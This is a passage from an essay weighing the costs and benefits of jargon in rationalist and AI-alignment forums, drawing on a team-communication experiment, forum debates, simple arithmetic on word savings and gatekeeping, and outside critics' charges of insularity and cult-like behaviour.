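The best evidence for shared terms comes from outside the forums. Reagans, Burt and Liu (2026), in *Jargonization, Language Development, and Team Performance*, put 465 people into 93 teams of five. Each member saw several abstract shapes, and the team had to work out by text message which shape they all had in common. Teams began with long descriptions, such as a figure with rabbit-like ears on a square head, and ended with messages such as "priest, swimmer, kneeler, bunny, sitter". The median time per round fell from almost nine minutes in the first to under two in the tenth, although some teams had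 stopped by then.

The researchers measured jargon as the share of nouns, verbs and adjectives in a team's messages. Among teams that had not yet developed much shared language, those that used more jargon were more accurate. Among teams far below average in shared language, those with average jargon got about 0.8 more answers right out of five than those with low jargon. Teams with a well-developed shared language were already near the maximum score. The researchers didn't assign jargon at random or preregister their predictions, so the evidence is only suggestive, but it fits what defenders of jargon say about their own experience.

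Reagans and colleagues think jargon helps because it reduces ambiguity, while the fourth drawback Askell lists is that it increases ambiguity. Both can be right, because the teams learned after every round whether they had chosen correctly. A pair who used "kneeler" for different shapes would soon find out, but two people who use "inner alignment" differently on a forum may never notice. Some alignment writers argue that their field has a special reason to be explicit even among colleagues, because it has no agreed textbook and researchers disagree about basic assumptions.

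The benefit also depends on how often a reader meets the term. Suppose it takes *L* words to explain a term once, and each later use takes *t* words where a plain phrase would take *p*. The term saves words once the number of uses *n* satisfies

$$n > \frac{L}{p - t}$$

"A trained system that works out how to reach a goal, which may not be the goal its developers trained it on" takes 22 words, and "a mesa-optimizer" takes two. If explaining the term takes 60 words (a guess), it saves words only from the fourth use. A reader who sees it only once has to read 62 words instead of 22.

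This calculation overstates how much the term saves, because a writer who has used the plain phrase once can write "such a system" afterwards. The saving within a single article is therefore small. Most of the benefit goes to a forum's regular members, who already know the term from earlier articles, rather than to outsiders.

Defenders also say that a short name makes an idea easier to think of and to combine with others, which they consider a greater benefit than brevity. They add that an unfamiliar word shows readers there is something to learn, whereas they may mistake a new idea in ordinary words for an old one. This is a good argument. For example, a reader who hears only that drivers can want to go to different places may take the orthogonality thesis for a truism.

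The claim that some terms have no everyday equivalent is weaker. A common example is "updated", which rationalists use for any change in how probable they think something is. Someone whose estimate rises from 10% to 20% has updated but hasn't changed their mind in the usual sense. They could give everyone the same information by saying "I now think it's somewhat more likely." In the discussion of Wiblin's post, NunoSempere objected that "deeply understand" lacks the connotations that "grok" has from the novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*. Wiblin replied that "grok" lacks them too for the roughly 97% of people who don't know the word.

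Terms can also lose their precision as they spread. In *Avoiding Jargon Confusion*, the LessWrong writer Raemon gives the example of "Schelling point", which means a place where people would meet if they couldn't communicate. People began using it, first as a joke, for any place they had arranged to meet, and it became hard to tell who knew the original meaning.

One commenter recommended self-explanatory names and suggested asking acquaintances what they think a candidate name means before adopting it. The commenter's example of a bad name was Raemon's "demon thread", for an online discussion that drifts into hostility even though everyone means well. Raemon defended the need for a term but added a clear definition to the original post and agreed to try "escalation spiral" in conversation. Another commenter pointed out that self-explanatory names carry a risk, because people who think they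 understand a name at first hearing are more likely to misuse it. An opaque name such as "mesa-optimizer" avoids that risk.

### Whom a barrier keeps out

Some members want jargon because it discourages outsiders. One commenter on *The Incomprehensibility Bluff* had believed that "jargon is basically good", partly because it kept casual outsiders away and made the group harder to hijack. The post changed their view significantly. They now thought that if every field is full of jargon, bluffers have more cover, and a public that can't follow the experts is vulnerable as well as ignorant. They didn't give up jargon, but suggested that people should feel more obliged to practise explaining their ideas to lay readers. By contrast, a forum reader who had always hated jargon wrote that a post in its favour had convinced them it was necessary.

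An example with invented numbers shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a forum has 1,000 visitors, of whom 100 are qualified to contribute. Jargon drives away 80% of the unqualified visitors and 60% of the qualified ones. The qualified share of those who stay is

$$\frac{100 \times 0.4}{100 \times 0.4 + 900 \times 0.2} = \frac{40}{220} \approx 18\%$$

The share of visitors who are qualified has risen from 10%, so the members who wanted a barrier will think it works. But the forum has also lost 60 people who could have contributed, and members have no way to know this.

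Wiblin doubts that jargon improves even the average quality of the people who join. He would prefer a fairly small community and doesn't object to keeping people out, but he thinks jargon keeps out the wrong ones. He says the most capable people are busy, "don't have time to waste" on working out what a group means, and don't care about signalling that they belong. If jargon drives away 80% of both the qualified and the unqualified visitors in the example, only 20 qualified visitors remain, and they still make up 10% of the total.

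For alignment, the most useful outsiders are probably machine learning researchers, and most of the experts in Field's survey had at most heard of the term "instrumental convergence". The critics who learn the vocabulary may also tend to be sympathetic, because people who suspect that the whole subject is far-fetched have little reason to learn its terms before saying so.

Other members don't want their posts to spread. They argue that ideas become distorted as they spread, that newcomers then bring the distorted versions back, and that people speak less freely when anyone might be reading. These problems are real, but jargon is a poor way to avoid them and a private forum would work better, because search engines index public posts whether or not strangers understand them.

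Members of a community cannot easily tell how many people its vocabulary has put off. One forum writer polled their own social media followers, found that they wanted more jargon, and acknowledged that the audience biased the result. People who disliked the jargon had probably stopped following.

Using the name MaximiseGood, a newcomer to effective altruism who did stay told Wiblin that the jargon had made them feel "like an idiot" and that the community sometimes felt like "a secret club". They would have preferred "what would have happened otherwise" to "counterfactual".

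Many writers on both sides would accept links or glossaries as a compromise. *JargonBot Beta Test* describes a LessWrong feature that shows AI-written definitions when a reader hovers over a term. Its author thinks speed matters, because asking a chatbot takes five to ten seconds and hovering takes at most one. The Ohio State participants could also hover over terms to see definitions, but they didn't do so.

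Readers may still feel unwelcome even if they open a definition. A commenter on *Sapir Whorf for Rationalists* thought a community looks "inaccessible and elitist" when someone uses an obscure term and everybody else replies as if it were normal. A glossary explains the term but doesn't change how that exchange looks to outsiders. In the discussion with Wiblin, Cameron Meyer Shorb had a simpler habit that doesn't require anyone to click through to a definition, which was to explain a term immediately after saying it, as in "to grok, to really deeply understand".

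### Insularity, fandom and "cults"

Critics outside the community often mention its vocabulary, though it didn't always put them off. In *Rat Traps*, Sheon Han describes enjoying rationalist blogs from 2015 and growing bored with them over the years. Han blames members who parroted terms such as "updating", "inferential distance" and "orthogonal" until they became clichés, not the concepts or the people who popularised them. Han argues that rationalists who want to persuade outsiders should drop the usual phrases, because people resist those "who don't speak the same dialect". Han also thinks the community, often accused of being a cult, may be turning into something less edgy, a fandom.

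Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports a similar charge from academics in late 2025. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, likened academics' old suspicion of alignment researchers to suspicion of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Such academics would hardly be reassured by a commenter called casebash, who argued in the Wiblin discussion that one advantage of jargon is that when people adopt the community's language, "we draw them into our worldview".

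Transformer, however, attributes the insularity mainly to shared funders, close friendships and romances, and a habit of publishing on LessWrong instead of at conferences, and hardly to vocabulary. (Transformer's own main funder is among the donors it describes.) David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, had written on LessWrong that unsupported claims made there lead some established academics to think its members are overconfident and know little. That complaint is about what people on the forum believe. The nearest thing to a complaint about language is one reason Krueger says researchers outside universities give for not publishing in machine learning venues: "We don't know how to write ML papers."

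Researchers who answer the charge mostly defend their speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time in AI. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, said it is much easier to take on someone he already knows than to vet a stranger. These are good reasons to work in a small circle and post results quickly, but they don't justify writing the posts in terms that only the circle knows.

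The charge of cult-like behaviour has a more serious basis than style. For *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Brennan, a member of the rationalist community, interviewed ten people associated with various groups around it. Several of these groups were abusive, and one was linked to six violent deaths. Most of the interviewees insisted that the groups' beliefs were the core of the problem and that isolation made it worse. Brennan adds that the groups attracted vulnerable people, and that groups with practical goals, such as learning to program, fared better than those that spent their days analysing one another. Brennan considers the community as a whole "remarkably functional".

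In one of Brennan's cases, members of Leverage Research, an organisation with its own theory of psychology, began to use "demons" as a metaphor for mental processes that they thought could pass from one person to another. Over time, many of them became more convinced that the occult was real. This could be an extreme example of Askell's fourth cost, in which a name makes a vague idea feel solid. But Brennan doesn't blame the word, and the group's other practices could have led to the same beliefs without it.

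To show that vocabulary creates the impression of a closed group, critics would need examples of people who formed that impression because of the words. MaximiseGood is the clearest example, but this is one person's account of their own reaction. Such accounts may be unreliable, since participants in the experiment on medical credentials didn't notice that technical language had influenced them. The academics in Transformer's article seem to have reacted to claims, people and institutions rather than to the vocabulary. Han read the vocabulary happily for years before starting to see it as a sign of imitation.

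Vocabulary may also affect credibility indirectly, because readers can use it to guess who the writer is. Han notes that a blogger who uses words like "Bayesian" and thanks friends for reading a draft probably has some connection to the rationalists. Readers who already think badly of rationalists may then think badly of the text too. If so, plain words would help an unknown writer, whose readers would have no other sign of the connection, but not one as well known as Yudkowsky.
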